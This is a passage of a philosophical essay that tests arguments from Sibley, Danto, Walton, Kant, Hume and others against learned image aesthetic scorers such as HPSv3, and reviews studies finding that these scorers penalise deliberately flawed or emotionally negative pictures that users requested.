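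Later defenders of principles proposed weaker ones. In 1990 Stephen Davies proposed principles that hold only within a type of work, such as Italian Renaissance paintings or Hollywood Westerns. John Bender suggested in 1995 that principles describe tendencies, so that works with a certain property tend to be better for having it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has shown that narrowing the type of work removes every counterexample to Davies's principles. Counterexamples don't refute Bender's version, but critics don't talk as though they were estimating probabilities, and one who called a film "almost certainly good" would seem not to have seen it.

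The entry makes a further objection to both. A critic could discover such principles only by observing works they had already judged to be good, so they must be able to judge works without principles. They would then have no reason to use the principles, which can be no more reliable than the observations they are based on.

This argument is convincing for a critic standing in front of a painting, but less so for a developer ranking a million images, most of which nobody will look at. A regularity can also be more reliable than the individual judgements it came from, because random errors cancel out when a model combines many judgements. For example, PickScore predicted users' choices slightly better than human experts did. Bender's tendencies describe what a reward model learns fairly well, even though they are a poor account of what critics do.

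Dorsch doubts the immediacy thesis. People expect a good critic to support the claim that a painting is balanced by pointing to features such as its symmetrical design. If those features are not evidence for the claim, it is hard to see why the critic should mention them. An experienced chess player spots a strong move at once, but only after years of explicit reasoning that has become habit, and Dorsch suggests that immediate aesthetic judgements might conceal similar reasoning. Yet he accepts Sibley's central point that, outside a few special cases, people cannot deduce aesthetic qualities from general principles. Even if critics reason without noticing, they don't seem to be applying rules that anyone could write down.

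### New works and close imitations

Without a principle that guarantees its results, a scorer can be right about every picture so far and wrong about the next. That is true of anything learned from examples, but anyone can check a rain forecast with a gauge. Sibley's argument implies that no instrument can check whether a picture is delicate. If a scorer and a critic disagree about a picture in a new style, listing the picture's features won't show which of them is right, and someone with taste has to look at it. A developer therefore can't use a scorer's record on older styles to establish that it works for a new one.

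The Degas example also suggests that a scorer is most likely to make mistakes when a successful picture and a failed imitation have similar features. Suppose that the scorer's output changes by at most 0.5 for each unit of distance between two pictures' features, and that the two pictures are 0.2 units apart. Their scores can then differ by at most 0.1, so under the Bradley–Terry model the scorer predicts that at most 52% of people will choose the successful picture. If 88% of experienced viewers would choose it, the true gap in scores is about 2. To match their choices, the scorer's output would have to change much more steeply between the two pictures, and the scorer would need examples of similar pairs to learn where those steep changes belong.

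Existing results are consistent with this prediction but don't test it. Scorers do worst on pairs with similar scores, but such pictures may look nothing alike, and people may disagree about them too. A better test would pair successful and failed works in the same style, chosen so that trained viewers clearly agree on which is which. Researchers could then compare a scorer's accuracy on these pairs with its accuracy on dissimilar pairs that viewers agree about just as strongly. If it did much worse on the close imitations, Sibley's example would identify a real weakness in learned scorers. Training on more pairs of this kind might reduce it, much as Su and colleagues used pairs of captions to train their model to check what a picture shows.

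## The argument that context and intention change what a work is worth

A failed imitation of Degas looks different in some way from a successful Degas, so a scorer could in principle learn to tell them apart. The philosopher Arthur Danto considered pairs of objects that look identical. If one object in such a pair is worth more as art than the other, a score that depends only on appearance must be wrong about at least one of them.

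### Objects that look the same

In 1964, Andy Warhol exhibited plywood boxes that looked like the shipping cartons for Brillo soap pads. In *The Artworld*, Danto (1964) asked why the boxes were art when the cartons were not. Materials could not explain the difference, since Brillo could have switched to plywood without producing art, and Warhol's boxes would still have been art if he had used cardboard. Danto answered that seeing something as art requires knowledge of artistic theory and history, which he called an "artworld".

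The same essay describes two imaginary murals for a science library. Each is a black horizontal line across a white ground, and the two look identical. One is called *Newton's First Law*, and its line is the path of a particle that no force disturbs. In *Newton's Third Law*, the line is the edge where two masses press against each other with equal force. *First Law* therefore shows a single space that continues beyond the picture, while *Third Law* shows two solid blocks. A critic could praise the feeling of pressure in *Third Law*, but the same remark about *First Law* would make no sense.

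The essay is about what counts as art, and Danto allowed that a Brillo box might not be good art. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later argued that for almost any artwork it is possible to imagine another that looks the same but differs in artistic value. For a function f that takes only pixels as input, this causes an obvious problem:

if pixels(A) = pixels(B), then f(A) = f(B)

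Suppose well-informed critics would give *First Law* 8 and *Third Law* 2. A score of 5 for both is wrong by 3 points for each work, and any other shared score is further off for one of them. Collecting more ratings would not reduce this error.

Whether the problem affects beauty is less clear. Danto thought that if one of two identical urinals was beautiful, the other had to be as well, even if Marcel Duchamp had exhibited only one. On that view, a pixels-only score could still represent aesthetic preferences and would fail only as a measure of artistic value. But according to the encyclopedia entry, theories of taste never had to ignore history. David Hume, for example, held that a critic must take the point of view of the audience the artist made the work for.

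### Walton's guernicas

Kendall Walton's essay *Categories of Art* (1970) argues that context affects even the qualities people see in a picture. Walton imagines a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", reliefs with the colours and shapes of Pablo Picasso's *Guernica* (1937). Each guernica's surface bulges out from the wall in a different way. People used to paintings take the flatness of Picasso's picture for granted and find its figures violent and dynamic. People used to guernicas would take the figures for granted and notice the flatness, so they might find the same picture cold and lifeless, or restful.

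In Walton's terms, flatness is "standard" for paintings, because a work without it would hardly count as a painting, but "variable" for guernicas. In *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects?*, Savčić (2025) separates two claims in Walton's argument. The psychological claim is that the category in which people see a work changes the qualities they perceive in it. The normative claim is that the work really has the qualities people perceive when they see it in the correct category. Painting is the correct category for *Guernica* because Picasso intended to make a painting and lived in a society that knew what paintings were, so anyone who finds it lifeless because it is flat is mistaken.

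Nick Zangwill defends a more limited role for categories. As Savčić explains, he thinks a work can have a fixed degree of liveliness and that people mention the category only to set a standard of comparison. Suppose paintings average 4 for liveliness, guernicas average 9 and Picasso's picture has 7. The picture is then lively for a painting and lifeless for a guernica, but a function of its appearance could still return 7 in both societies.

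Savčić objects that on this account no painting could be livelier than a flat guernica, since guernicas are livelier as a class. That doesn't follow, because a painting can be far livelier than the average painting. A better objection is that Zangwill gives no complete list of the qualities that depend on form alone. Zangwill also limits his claim about look-alikes to abstract works that don't depend on context. He accepts that the beauty of a picture *as* a picture of a tree depends partly on what it represents, so his defence does not cover *Guernica* itself or Francisco Goya's painting of a firing squad.

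### What a scorer would need to know

The obvious reply to Danto and Walton is to give the function more input. HPSv3 already takes a caption along with the picture, so it could give the two Newton murals different scores if their titles served as captions. But titles are only a small part of the relevant context. Walton lists four considerations that help to determine the correct category for a work:

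- The work has many of the features that are standard for the category.
- It is better, or more pleasing, when people see it in that category.
- The artist intended or expected people to see it that way.
- The artist's society already recognised the category.

A program with a list of categories could try to assess the first two from the picture, but the other two require historical information. Daniel Nathan objected in 1973 that the work's own features are usually enough. He argued that even if nobody had known Arnold Schönberg's intentions, a sensitive critic could have noticed that Schönberg's early twelve-tone pieces broke the existing rules, and could have proposed a new category for them.

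Walton replied that any work fits countless absurd categories. For example, a piece by Stravinsky belongs to the category of works whose first, seventeenth and twenty-first harmonic intervals are major seconds. Choosing the category in which the work seems best would not solve this. A story full of clichés might score 3 as a thriller and 9 in some invented category where clichés are not standard, but taking the higher score would rate a mediocre story as a masterpiece. A scorer therefore needs information about history, or at least some restriction on the categories it can use.

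Part of that information can come from training. Walton, in *Aesthetic Properties* (2020), agrees that people usually learn to see works in a category through exposure to similar works, and then do so automatically. A scorer's training set could have a similar effect. If nearly every picture in it is sharp, the scorer may learn to treat blur as a defect. It would then judge each work by what is usual in that set, whether or not that standard suits the work.

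The list of relevant context may also keep growing. Danto describes styles with a table of yes-or-no features. Two features, such as whether a painting is representational and whether it is expressionist, give four possible styles, and a third gives eight. When an artist makes a new feature H relevant to painting, every earlier painting becomes non-H, and critics can compare it with the new paintings in that respect. The relevant context therefore includes the state of art both when the artist made the work and when someone judges it.

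Suppose that a scorer uses the formula

score = 2G + bH

where G and H are 1 if a painting has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. If every painting in the training set has H = 0, then bH is always zero, and b = 5 fits the ratings exactly as well as b = −5. The ratings contain no evidence about whether the first H painting is a breakthrough or a failure. Developers can retrain the scorer once people have judged some H paintings, so the difficulty is temporary for each new feature, but it returns with the next one.

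None of this refutes the representation claim, because the relevant context is finite at any given time. Many new features will also make little difference to old works. Few people would change their opinion of Titian's paintings because he never used an inkjet printer. Sometimes, though, there may be no correct answer to represent. Walton thought it was probably undecidable whether people should see Alberto Giacometti's thin metal figures simply as sculptures, which makes them look emaciated, or as part of a category where thinness is standard. A function could return a score for each category but could not determine which category was right.

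Savčić argues that the pictures made by AICAN, a system from Rutgers University, all lack both an artist's intention and an established category to settle how people should see them. AICAN's training penalised it for imitating established styles, and no human artist took part in making the pictures Savčić discusses. A picture generated from a prompt is different, because the prompt records part of what its writer wanted.

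### Asking for an ugly picture

Guo and colleagues tested whether reward models use an intention stated in the prompt. They had a language model rewrite each of 300 ordinary image captions to ask for two to four qualities that people usually consider bad, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Image generators then made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. Each reward model scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt, so a model that accounted for the request should have given the deliberately flawed picture the higher score.

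The researchers used the same language model to rewrite the captions and to choose which picture better matched the new prompt, and they removed ties. The model's choices agreed well with people's (a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different language model, GPT-5-Chat, gave the same answer for 85.3% of pairs. Using a language model as the standard will have introduced some errors, but hardly enough to explain the differences between scorers.

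| Scorer | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP (no preference training) | 0.965 | 0.888 |
| CLIP (no preference training) | 0.913 | 0.810 |
| PickScore | 0.851 | 0.713 |
| HPS | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.565 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 0.381 | 0.385 |

HPSv3 scored the wrong picture higher 62% of the time. In one example, the prompt specified poor lighting and a noisy, low-quality image. HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the picture that matched this description and 11.56 to a polished one.

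Accuracy alone is misleading here. Judging from the other statistics reported for CLIP, the flawed picture was the right answer in roughly 90% of pairs or more, so a scorer that always chose it would have been highly accurate. AUROC corrects for this imbalance. It is the chance that a scorer favours the flawed picture more strongly in a pair where that picture is the right answer than in a pair where it isn't, and guessing would give 0.5. The exact figures are uncertain because the polished picture was the right answer in only a few pairs, but BLIP and CLIP still come first and HPSv3 last.

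The scorers built on BLIP and CLIP all did worse than BLIP and CLIP themselves, which suggests that preference training weakened their response to the prompt, as Su and colleagues found with pairs of captions. How much worse they did varied greatly. PickScore and HPS, which had the highest accuracy among the trained scorers, learned from users' choices, while ImageReward and HPSv2 learned from annotators'. Someone who asks for a blurry picture knows that they want one, whereas an annotator may pick the nicer image. This explanation is tentative, since ImageReward's AUROC is about the same as PickScore's and HPSv3's data included choices by Midjourney users.

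The test counted the picture that matched the prompt as correct, but annotators might well have preferred the polished one anyway, so the test also doesn't show that HPSv3 predicts preferences badly. Guo and colleagues accept this, but the results are still evidence against using HPSv3's score to measure whether users got what they asked for.

Some generators trained on such scores had the same problem. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX trained to raise its HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. Only about 36% of its pictures from rewritten prompts matched those prompts better than its ordinary pictures did. The evidence is weaker for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Training it on PickScore made its deliberately flawed pictures more polished but did not significantly reduce how often they were the better match.

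### Faces, photographs and paintings

Deliberately bad pictures can differ from good ones in many ways, so Guo and colleagues also ran a narrower test. They generated pictures of happy people and edited them to show anger, fear or sadness, trying to change nothing else. They then tested which version the reward models chose for a prompt that described the negative emotion.

| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
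|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3 therefore chose a happy face about four times out of five when the prompt called for an angry one. This is stronger evidence than the test with rewritten captions, because image quality can't explain much of the difference. A scorer with this bias would be unreliable for judging illustrations of a tragedy.

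The researchers also selected 2,928 real photographs from AVA with features such as motion blur, film grain or extreme exposure. For each one, a language model wrote a caption that included the unusual style and another that described only the content. An image generator then made a clean picture from the content-only caption. Even when the full caption asked for the unusual style, HPSv3 scored the clean picture an average of 5.90 points higher than the original photograph. For photographs that imitated or showed the wear of old film, the average gap was 13.2 points.

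These gaps are large, but the comparison is less controlled than the one with faces. The clean pictures came from an AI generator, and HPSv3 may have rewarded their gloss as well as penalising the blur. A language model also inferred which flaws the photographers intended. A better test of whether HPSv3 responds to intention would compare each photograph with a sharpened copy and use the photographers' own accounts of what they meant to do.

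About 10,000 paintings had an average HPSv3 score of 5.86, which would have ranked tenth of the 12 entries on the model's leaderboard in August 2025. BLIP gave the paintings and their captions an average matching score of 0.996, compared with 0.086 after the researchers shuffled the captions. Guo and colleagues conclude that reward models could understand the paintings but penalised them for departing from mainstream taste. But BLIP's result shows only that a network could recognise what the paintings depicted. A language model generated the captions from the pictures, so they could describe a crooked figure but not reliably explain why the artist had made it crooked. HPSv3 lacked the kind of context that Danto and Walton thought a critic needed.

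### Pleasing the majority by default

Guo and colleagues think that when a generator overrides requests, it aligns its users with the average taste that its developers aligned it with. They call this "reversed alignment". Someone who asks for a harsh, badly lit portrait and repeatedly gets a flattering one may conclude that their idea was wrong. The researchers showed experimentally that some models override requests, but they did not follow any users to see whether their taste changed.

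One objection is that a company has to choose some default, and it is sensible to choose one that pleases most people. Most users who ask for a picture of a dog presumably want an attractive one, and many flaws described as artistic have no artistic value. Guo and colleagues reply that, of their 12 qualities, only low clarity looks like a technical fault, and that photographers use even blur deliberately to suggest movement or emotion. They add that developers should not sacrifice a minority's experience to please the majority.

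Their reply is convincing about explicit requests, but the objection is about what a generator should do when users don't say what they want. It could make attractive pictures by default and ugly ones on request. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may reasonably favour general preferences until a user asks for something else, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to in the argument about majorities.

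Some generators can make attractive pictures and also ugly ones when asked, so the failure to do both comes from particular training objectives rather than from aesthetic training in general. Nano Banana, a Google model, followed the rewritten prompts much more fully than the others, and its average HPSv3 score fell by 9.4 points when the prompt asked for bad qualities, compared with 1.1 for DanceFlux. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-Image also handles both kinds of request well. FLUX.1 Krea, whose developers trained it towards their own taste, did best among the FLUX models, but they started from a different version of FLUX, so their choice of objective may not be the reason.

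### Scores that depend on the intention

One way to protect a user's intention is to score it separately from aesthetic quality. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes one reward for matching the prompt, which ignores aesthetic merit, and another for "intrinsic visual quality". Separate rewards show when the two conflict but don't resolve the conflict. Suppose a user asks for a blurry picture. A blurry result might get 9 for matching the prompt and 3 for quality, while a sharp one gets 5 and 9. If a developer adds the two rewards, the sharp picture wins 14 to 12.

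*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a system that switches some rewards on or off depending on the prompt. A language model labels the user's intent as strict, neutral or open, and a reward for obeying constraints applies only to strict prompts. If someone asks for a country road in an Impressionist style, the generator can add flowers or a woman without losing points. Other penalties apply only when the fault they target conflicts with the prompt. However, the reward for general preference is always on, so it would still favour a more attractive picture when someone asks for an ugly one.

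Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *PortraitAes*, change the aesthetic score itself. Their model sorts portraits into nine intents, including functional, commercial, artistic and snapshot. It rates each portrait from 1 to 5 on six dimensions and takes a weighted average:

S = Σ w_d(c) · s_d

Here s_d is the rating on dimension d, and w_d(c) is the weight of that dimension for intent c. The weights add up to 1.

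| Intent | Structure | Composition | Image quality | Tone | Theme and style | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Commercial | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Artistic | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Suppose a blurred portrait of a dancer gets 1 for image quality, 5 for emotion and 4 for every other dimension. Its overall score is 3.00 as a commercial portrait and 4.15 as an artistic one. The model also uses the intent when it rates each dimension, so it can penalise the blur less in an artistic portrait.

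PortraitAes's scores had a correlation of 0.924 with the reference scores for 1,600 portraits, and 0.829 for 1,000 portraits that were closer together in quality. But a language model produced the reference scores by applying rules that experts had written, and experts checked the results. The correlations measure how well PortraitAes reproduces that procedure, not how well it predicts people's judgements. Xie and colleagues did not test a version without the intents, so it is unclear how much the intents contributed.

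A more basic limitation of PortraitAes as an answer to Danto is that it infers the photographer's intent from the picture. The final score therefore depends only on the pixels, so two identical photographs must get the same score even if one photographer wanted a passport picture and the other a work of art. It would be easy to let the photographer state the intent instead, since the formula works with any set of weights.

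Stating the intent would not always be enough. In the 1980s, the German photographer Thomas Ruff made portraits in the style of passport photographs, with blank expressions and even lighting, and later printed them about two metres high. Suppose that one of them gets 5 for structure, 4 for composition, 5 for image quality, 3 for tone, 2 for theme and style and 1 for emotion. It scores 4.00 as a functional portrait, but telling the system that Ruff meant it as art lowers the score to 2.65, because emotion has the largest weight for artistic portraits. The weights reflect what people usually want from an artistic portrait, but Ruff's portraits depend on withholding emotion.

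## Liking something and judging it well

A scoring model could take account of Thomas Ruff's intentions and the history of passport photography, and predict exactly how many visitors would like his portraits. But if visitors can be wrong about whether the portraits are good, the prediction would not settle that question. Anyone who thinks visitors can be wrong needs to explain what judging a portrait good adds to predicting that people will like it. Immanuel Kant's explanation is the best known.

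### Kant's two marks of a judgement of taste

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant thought that every judgement of taste meets two conditions. It rests on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure, so a list of a palace's measurements doesn't settle whether the palace is beautiful. The person making it also claims that it is valid for everyone, as though beauty were a property of the building. "Canary wine is pleasant" is not a judgement of taste because it is not claimed to be valid for everyone, and neither is "the palace has 40 windows", because it doesn't rest on a feeling.

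In *On the Aesthetic Taste*, an extract from his *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant says that someone who calls a poem beautiful demands that other people agree, whether or not they have agreed before, rather than predicting that they will. He contrasts this with a host who knows how to please all his guests. People say that the host has taste, but he relies only on generalisations about what guests enjoy.

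HPSv3 predicts which of two pictures people will prefer. If it predicts that 88% will choose one picture, it also predicts that 12% will choose the other, without implying that the 12% are mistaken. On Kant's account, a judgement of beauty does imply that anyone who disagrees with it is mistaken, even if that is the 88%.

Kant thinks people may demand agreement because pleasure in beauty is "disinterested", meaning roughly that it doesn't depend on wanting anything. When someone asks whether a palace is beautiful, a person might answer that rulers wasted the people's labour on it, or that a comfortable hut would do on a desert island. Kant grants all this but says it doesn't answer the question, which was whether merely looking at the palace pleases them. If the pleasure depends on no private want, he argues, the person can find no private cause for it and must expect everyone to share it.

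That last step is doubtful. Someone with no wish to own a painting may still like it because a similar one hung in their childhood home. Friedrich Nietzsche made a different objection, that Kant separates beauty from people's passionate and individual lives. Kant could reply that if the pleasure came from what varies between people, nobody would be entitled to demand that others agree. But that is as good a reason to stop demanding agreement as it is to accept his account of the pleasure.

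Disinterest matters in practice to the learning claim. A Pick-a-Pic user making a birthday card may choose the picture with the most room for text, and the click enters the dataset as an ordinary preference. Asking people to compare pictures they will never use would remove some of these cases. The demand for agreement matters only to the adequacy claim.

### A reward model trained on Hume's critics

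David Hume's account is more promising for anyone who wants a score to measure merit. He agreed that beauty depends on sentiment but denied that everyone's sentiment deserves equal weight. Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, compares ranking the minor poet John Ogilby level with John Milton to claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. The standard, he says, is the "joint verdict" of true judges, who have five qualities:

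- good sense, which lets them see how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose
- delicacy, which lets them notice small ingredients
- practice in the art
- experience of comparing works of different kinds and quality
- freedom from prejudice.

Hume illustrates delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine and call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

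If the standard of taste is the joint verdict of true judges, as Hume held, then a reward model that was trained only on their verdicts and reproduced their joint verdict for new works would predict what is good by predicting what they like. That would answer the objection as Hume understood it. Kant would not accept this answer, because he refused to let any number of critics decide for him whether something is beautiful. Whether such a model is adequate therefore depends on whether being right about beauty involves anything more than agreeing with good judges.

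According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Taste*, Hume's judge perceives a work better rather than applying a standard to it, like someone who sees that a distant figure is a stranger and not a friend. HPSv3's developers selected annotators who gave the accepted answers. Sancho's kinsmen disagreed with the crowd and named different flaws, so a screen for agreement might well have rejected both. For a test closer to Hume's, developers could hide a flaw, like the key in the wine. They could show candidates two copies of a picture, one with a shadow slightly out of place, and keep the people who notice. This would test delicacy, but not whether people who notice more also reach better verdicts.

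Hume insists that identifying the true judges is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. But his own evidence risks being circular. He says the best way to establish someone's delicacy is to appeal to models that many nations and ages have approved. If people identify good judges by their response to good works, they need another way to identify the good works. Hume's answer is the test of time. Homer pleased Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased Paris and London, where no local fashion or authority supported his reputation.

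Hume also thought true judges were rare, so it may be hard to collect enough comparisons from them to train a model like HPSv3, which needed over a million. Fewer comparisons might be enough if the judges agree closely, because their labels would be less noisy. In Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's study of fine-tuned language models, readers with MFA training agreed about the quality of prose far more than general readers did. Hume would expect this, but the MFA readers may have agreed because similar writing programmes taught them to prefer the same style, rather than because they were better judges.

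Even a large panel of true judges would not produce a single ranking. Hume thought that some differences of taste are blameless because they come from age or temperament. A reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and there is no standard for deciding between these preferences. A function that represented the judges' preferences would therefore need the reader's age and temperament as inputs.

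### Why anyone else should care

In 2002 the philosopher Jerrold Levinson argued that the real problem is why other people should care what the critics prefer, not how to identify them. A contented reader of thrillers can accept that true judges exist and prefer Virgil, and still ask why that should matter to her. Levinson's answer starts from works that have pleased many kinds of people over long periods. Critics who appreciate those works are good at finding others that are equally rewarding, so their preferences are evidence of satisfactions that the thriller reader is missing.

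*A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* follows Levinson and holds that people want a standard so that they can predict which works will please them most. On this view the norm is again a forecast, though not the kind HPSv3 makes. Suppose a reader would now rate a thriller 6 and a Latin poem 3, but after a year's study would rate the poem 9 and the thriller still 6. A model trained on her present choices ranks the thriller first, which matches her preferences now. A model trained on critics ranks the poem first, which would match her preferences after the year of study. Neither ranking shows whether the improvement is worth a year's work, and if she never studies Latin, the critics' score will remain a wrong prediction of what she enjoys.

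Hume observes that many people have only a faint sense of beauty by themselves but can relish a fine stroke once somebody points it out. A critic who shows a reader how a line works may change what she enjoys, which a score of 9 can't do because it gives her nothing to look for.

Levinson later raised the problem that people who all became ideal critics might lose what is individual in their taste. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* argues that his solutions fail and that the problem may not be genuine. Hume's blameless differences suggest one answer, because two true judges can both see what is good in Ovid and Tacitus and still have different favourites.

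### What repeated viewing does to liking

People often like something more just because they have encountered it repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. If this is how famous paintings stay popular, the test of time is much weaker evidence of quality than Hume thought.

Cutting (2003) tested whether people prefer pictures that are reproduced more often, using 66 pairs of mostly Impressionist pictures. The pictures in each pair were by the same artist and similar in style, date and subject. He and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries for reproductions and found 4,232 in 980 books. When 166 undergraduates chose the picture they liked better in each pair, they picked the more often reproduced one 59% of the time. They said they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures, and students who had taken art history courses showed the same preference as those who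 hadn't.

Publishers may reproduce the better pictures more often, and students may be able to see that they are better. Cutting therefore repeated the test with 63 children aged six to nine, who had seen much less art. They chose the more published picture only 51% of the time, so their choices did not match the adults'. Their choices weren't random, though, since the age groups largely agreed and seemed to like bright colours.

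Over 21 lectures, he then showed students the less published picture from each of 51 pairs four times and the more published one once, for about two seconds each time. In a later class, 116 students chose the more published picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in the first study.

In Bradley–Terry terms, a pair with these average percentages went from a gap of 0.28 in favour of the more published picture to a gap of 0.08 in favour of the other. Three extra glimpses more than offset whatever had produced the original preference. The classes compared were taught two years apart, so other differences may have contributed, but 41 of the 51 pairs shifted in the same direction.

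Cutting attributes both the original preference and the shift to exposure, without appealing to quality. His experiments don't establish that. Quality could have produced part of the original preference and exposure the later change, though he points out that this explanation needs two processes instead of one. The children may have lacked the practice that Hume thought necessary. And how often the pictures appeared in books explained only about 30% of the variation in preference between pairs. The results still count against the test of time, since a painting could keep its place in the canon partly because publishers keep printing it.

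In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment that tested whether a painting's quality changes how repeated viewing affects people's liking for it. They repeatedly showed study groups paintings by the respected Victorian artist John Everett Millais and by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics", then asked people how much they liked them. Repeated viewing made people like Kinkade's paintings less, but not Millais's. The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* quotes one of the researchers as saying that people came to like the Millais paintings more, which goes further than the researchers' own summary.

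Hume would have predicted the result for Kinkade, since he wrote that a florid and superficial beauty pleases at first but soon palls. Meskin and colleagues suggest, as a rough test, that a picture is probably bad if people like it less the more they see it.

Two painters are not enough to establish such a test. On Daniel Berlyne's theory, any picture simpler than the viewer's ideal should lose its appeal with repetition, so people may have come to like Kinkade's paintings less because they are simple rather than because they are bad. Showing people good simple pictures and bad complicated ones would separate the two explanations. The researchers considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan, whose work critics had described as deliberately crude, in a follow-up, but dropped the idea after coming to like the paintings themselves. Choosing examples this way is risky because excluding every apparently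 bad painting that people come to like leaves only paintings that confirm the test.

The experiments mean that, for developers, when a choice is made matters as much as who makes it. Suppose viewers rate a glowing cottage 7 at first and 5 after a month, and rate a misty landscape 6 both times. A scorer trained on choices made at first sight will learn to score the cottage higher, while one trained on choices made a month later will learn to score the landscape higher. Hume warned that a "flutter or hurry of thought" on first reading a work confuses people's sense of its beauty, and an annotator who compares two images in seconds is still at that stage when choosing.

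Waiting doesn't guarantee better data, though, since Cutting's students changed their preferences for a reason unrelated to merit. Developers could show every picture equally often for several weeks before collecting choices. That would even out recent exposure, but not a lifetime of seeing some pictures on posters and calendars. A function can still represent preferences that change with exposure, because it can take the number of viewings as an input. The claim that such a function can be learned is harder to defend, because choices made at one time may identify the wrong function for another.

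### Taste as something people learn from reward

Exposure is only one way taste changes. *A Theoretical Framework for How We Learn Aesthetic Values* (Aleem, Correa-Herran and Grzywacz, 2020) models the development of taste as reinforcement learning, which engineers also use to train image generators. In this model, a thing's aesthetic value is the reward a person has learned to expect from things with its features. Someone who has enjoyed ripe apples learns to value their colour and shape, and then values the same features in a painting of an apple.

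The expected reward is a weighted sum of features multiplied by the person's motivation m, which lies between 0 and 1:

v = m · (w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …)

Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the features, and the w's are the person's weights. After each experience, every weight changes by

k · m · (r* − (w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …)) · u

where k is the learning rate, r* is the reward that a fully motivated person would get, and u is the feature to which the weight belongs.

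Suppose a person's weight for muted colours is 0.2, k is 0.5 and friends praise every muted picture the person admires, for a reward of 1. With full motivation, the weight rises to 0.6 after one experience and 0.8 after two. With a motivation of 0.2, it rises only to 0.28 after the first. If friends give no reward, a fully motivated person's weight falls to 0.1 after one experience. People who start with the same weights can therefore develop different tastes, either because they care about different things or because their societies reward different things. The rewards and motivations also vary at random, so the weights keep changing.

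The weighted sum is much like the one Iigaya and colleagues fitted to ratings of paintings, except that here the weights change with experience. If Aleem and colleagues are right, a scorer trained on this year's choices estimates this year's weights. They explored their theoretical model with simulations, so their work shows how tastes could diverge and drift but not how fast they do.

The model's account of aesthetic value is nearly the opposite of Kant's. In the model, an apple-like picture has its highest value when motivation is highest. Kant remarks that hungry people relish anything edible, and that we can tell which of them have taste only after they have eaten.

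The model allows for one kind of mistake, when an expected reward differs from the actual one. But a person whose expectations were always accurate would have nothing left to learn under the model, and could still, on Kant's view, be wrong about what is beautiful. A theory of how people come to like things supports the representation claim, but it doesn't provide the standard of correctness that the adequacy claim needs.

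### Taking someone else's word for it

Someone who has read excellent reviews of a film but hasn't seen it will usually say it is supposed to be beautiful, not that it is beautiful. The philosopher Richard Wollheim turned this reluctance into his acquaintance principle in the 1980 edition of *Art and Its Objects*. The principle holds that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the object and that, except within narrow limits, one person cannot pass them on to another. Kant had similarly observed that people want to see a coat or a house for themselves before they call it beautiful.

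If the principle is right, it also applies to learned scores, because a score from HPSv3 is in effect the pooled testimony of its annotators. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with such testimony. Some think it cannot give anyone knowledge of beauty. Robert Hopkins argued in 2011 that it can make this knowledge available, but that a further rule forbids people from basing their own judgements on it. Aaron Meskin, one of the researchers who tested Kinkade's paintings, argued in 2004 that testimony about art can give knowledge and that people distrust it mainly because so much of it is unreliable.

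If Meskin's explanation is right, the acquaintance principle is a rule of thumb that better scorers would weaken. People agree much more about landscapes than about artworks, so his explanation predicts that they will be more willing to call a valley beautiful on a friend's word than a painting. If they were equally reluctant in both cases, the unreliability of testimony could not be the whole explanation.

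The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that people sometimes judge beauty on authority, or infer it from past cases, and says the link between judgement and pleasure must be loose enough to allow this. Someone who believes on good authority that a destroyed temple was beautiful doesn't seem to be breaking any rule. The principle is more plausible as a limit on when a person may present a verdict as their own.

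Scores still have many uses under even the strictest version of the principle. A person can buy a cinema ticket because of the reviews without judging the film, and a developer can rank pictures by predicting which ones people will choose without calling any of them beautiful. The principle is therefore an objection to the adequacy claim but not to the other three.

### The value of judging for oneself

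Deferring to experts would often be the quickest way to reach correct verdicts, yet people are reluctant to do it. In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen explains this by comparing judging art to playing a game. Someone doing a crossword tries to fill in the right letters but doesn't copy them from the answer page, because they value working them out. Similarly, people looking at a painting try to judge it correctly, but the point of trying is the looking, comparing and thinking it involves. If they weren't trying to get it right, they would have less reason to look so carefully.

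Even a perfect scorer would not answer this objection to the adequacy claim. Suppose that a correct verdict is worth 1 to a gallery visitor, and that working out a verdict herself is worth 3. If her own verdicts are right 60% of the time, judging for herself is worth 0.6 + 3 = 3.6 on average, while deferring to a scorer that is right 90% of the time is worth only 0.9. But a hotel manager choosing 200 prints may get nothing from working out the verdicts himself, and then deferring is worth more to him, at 0.9 compared with 0.6.

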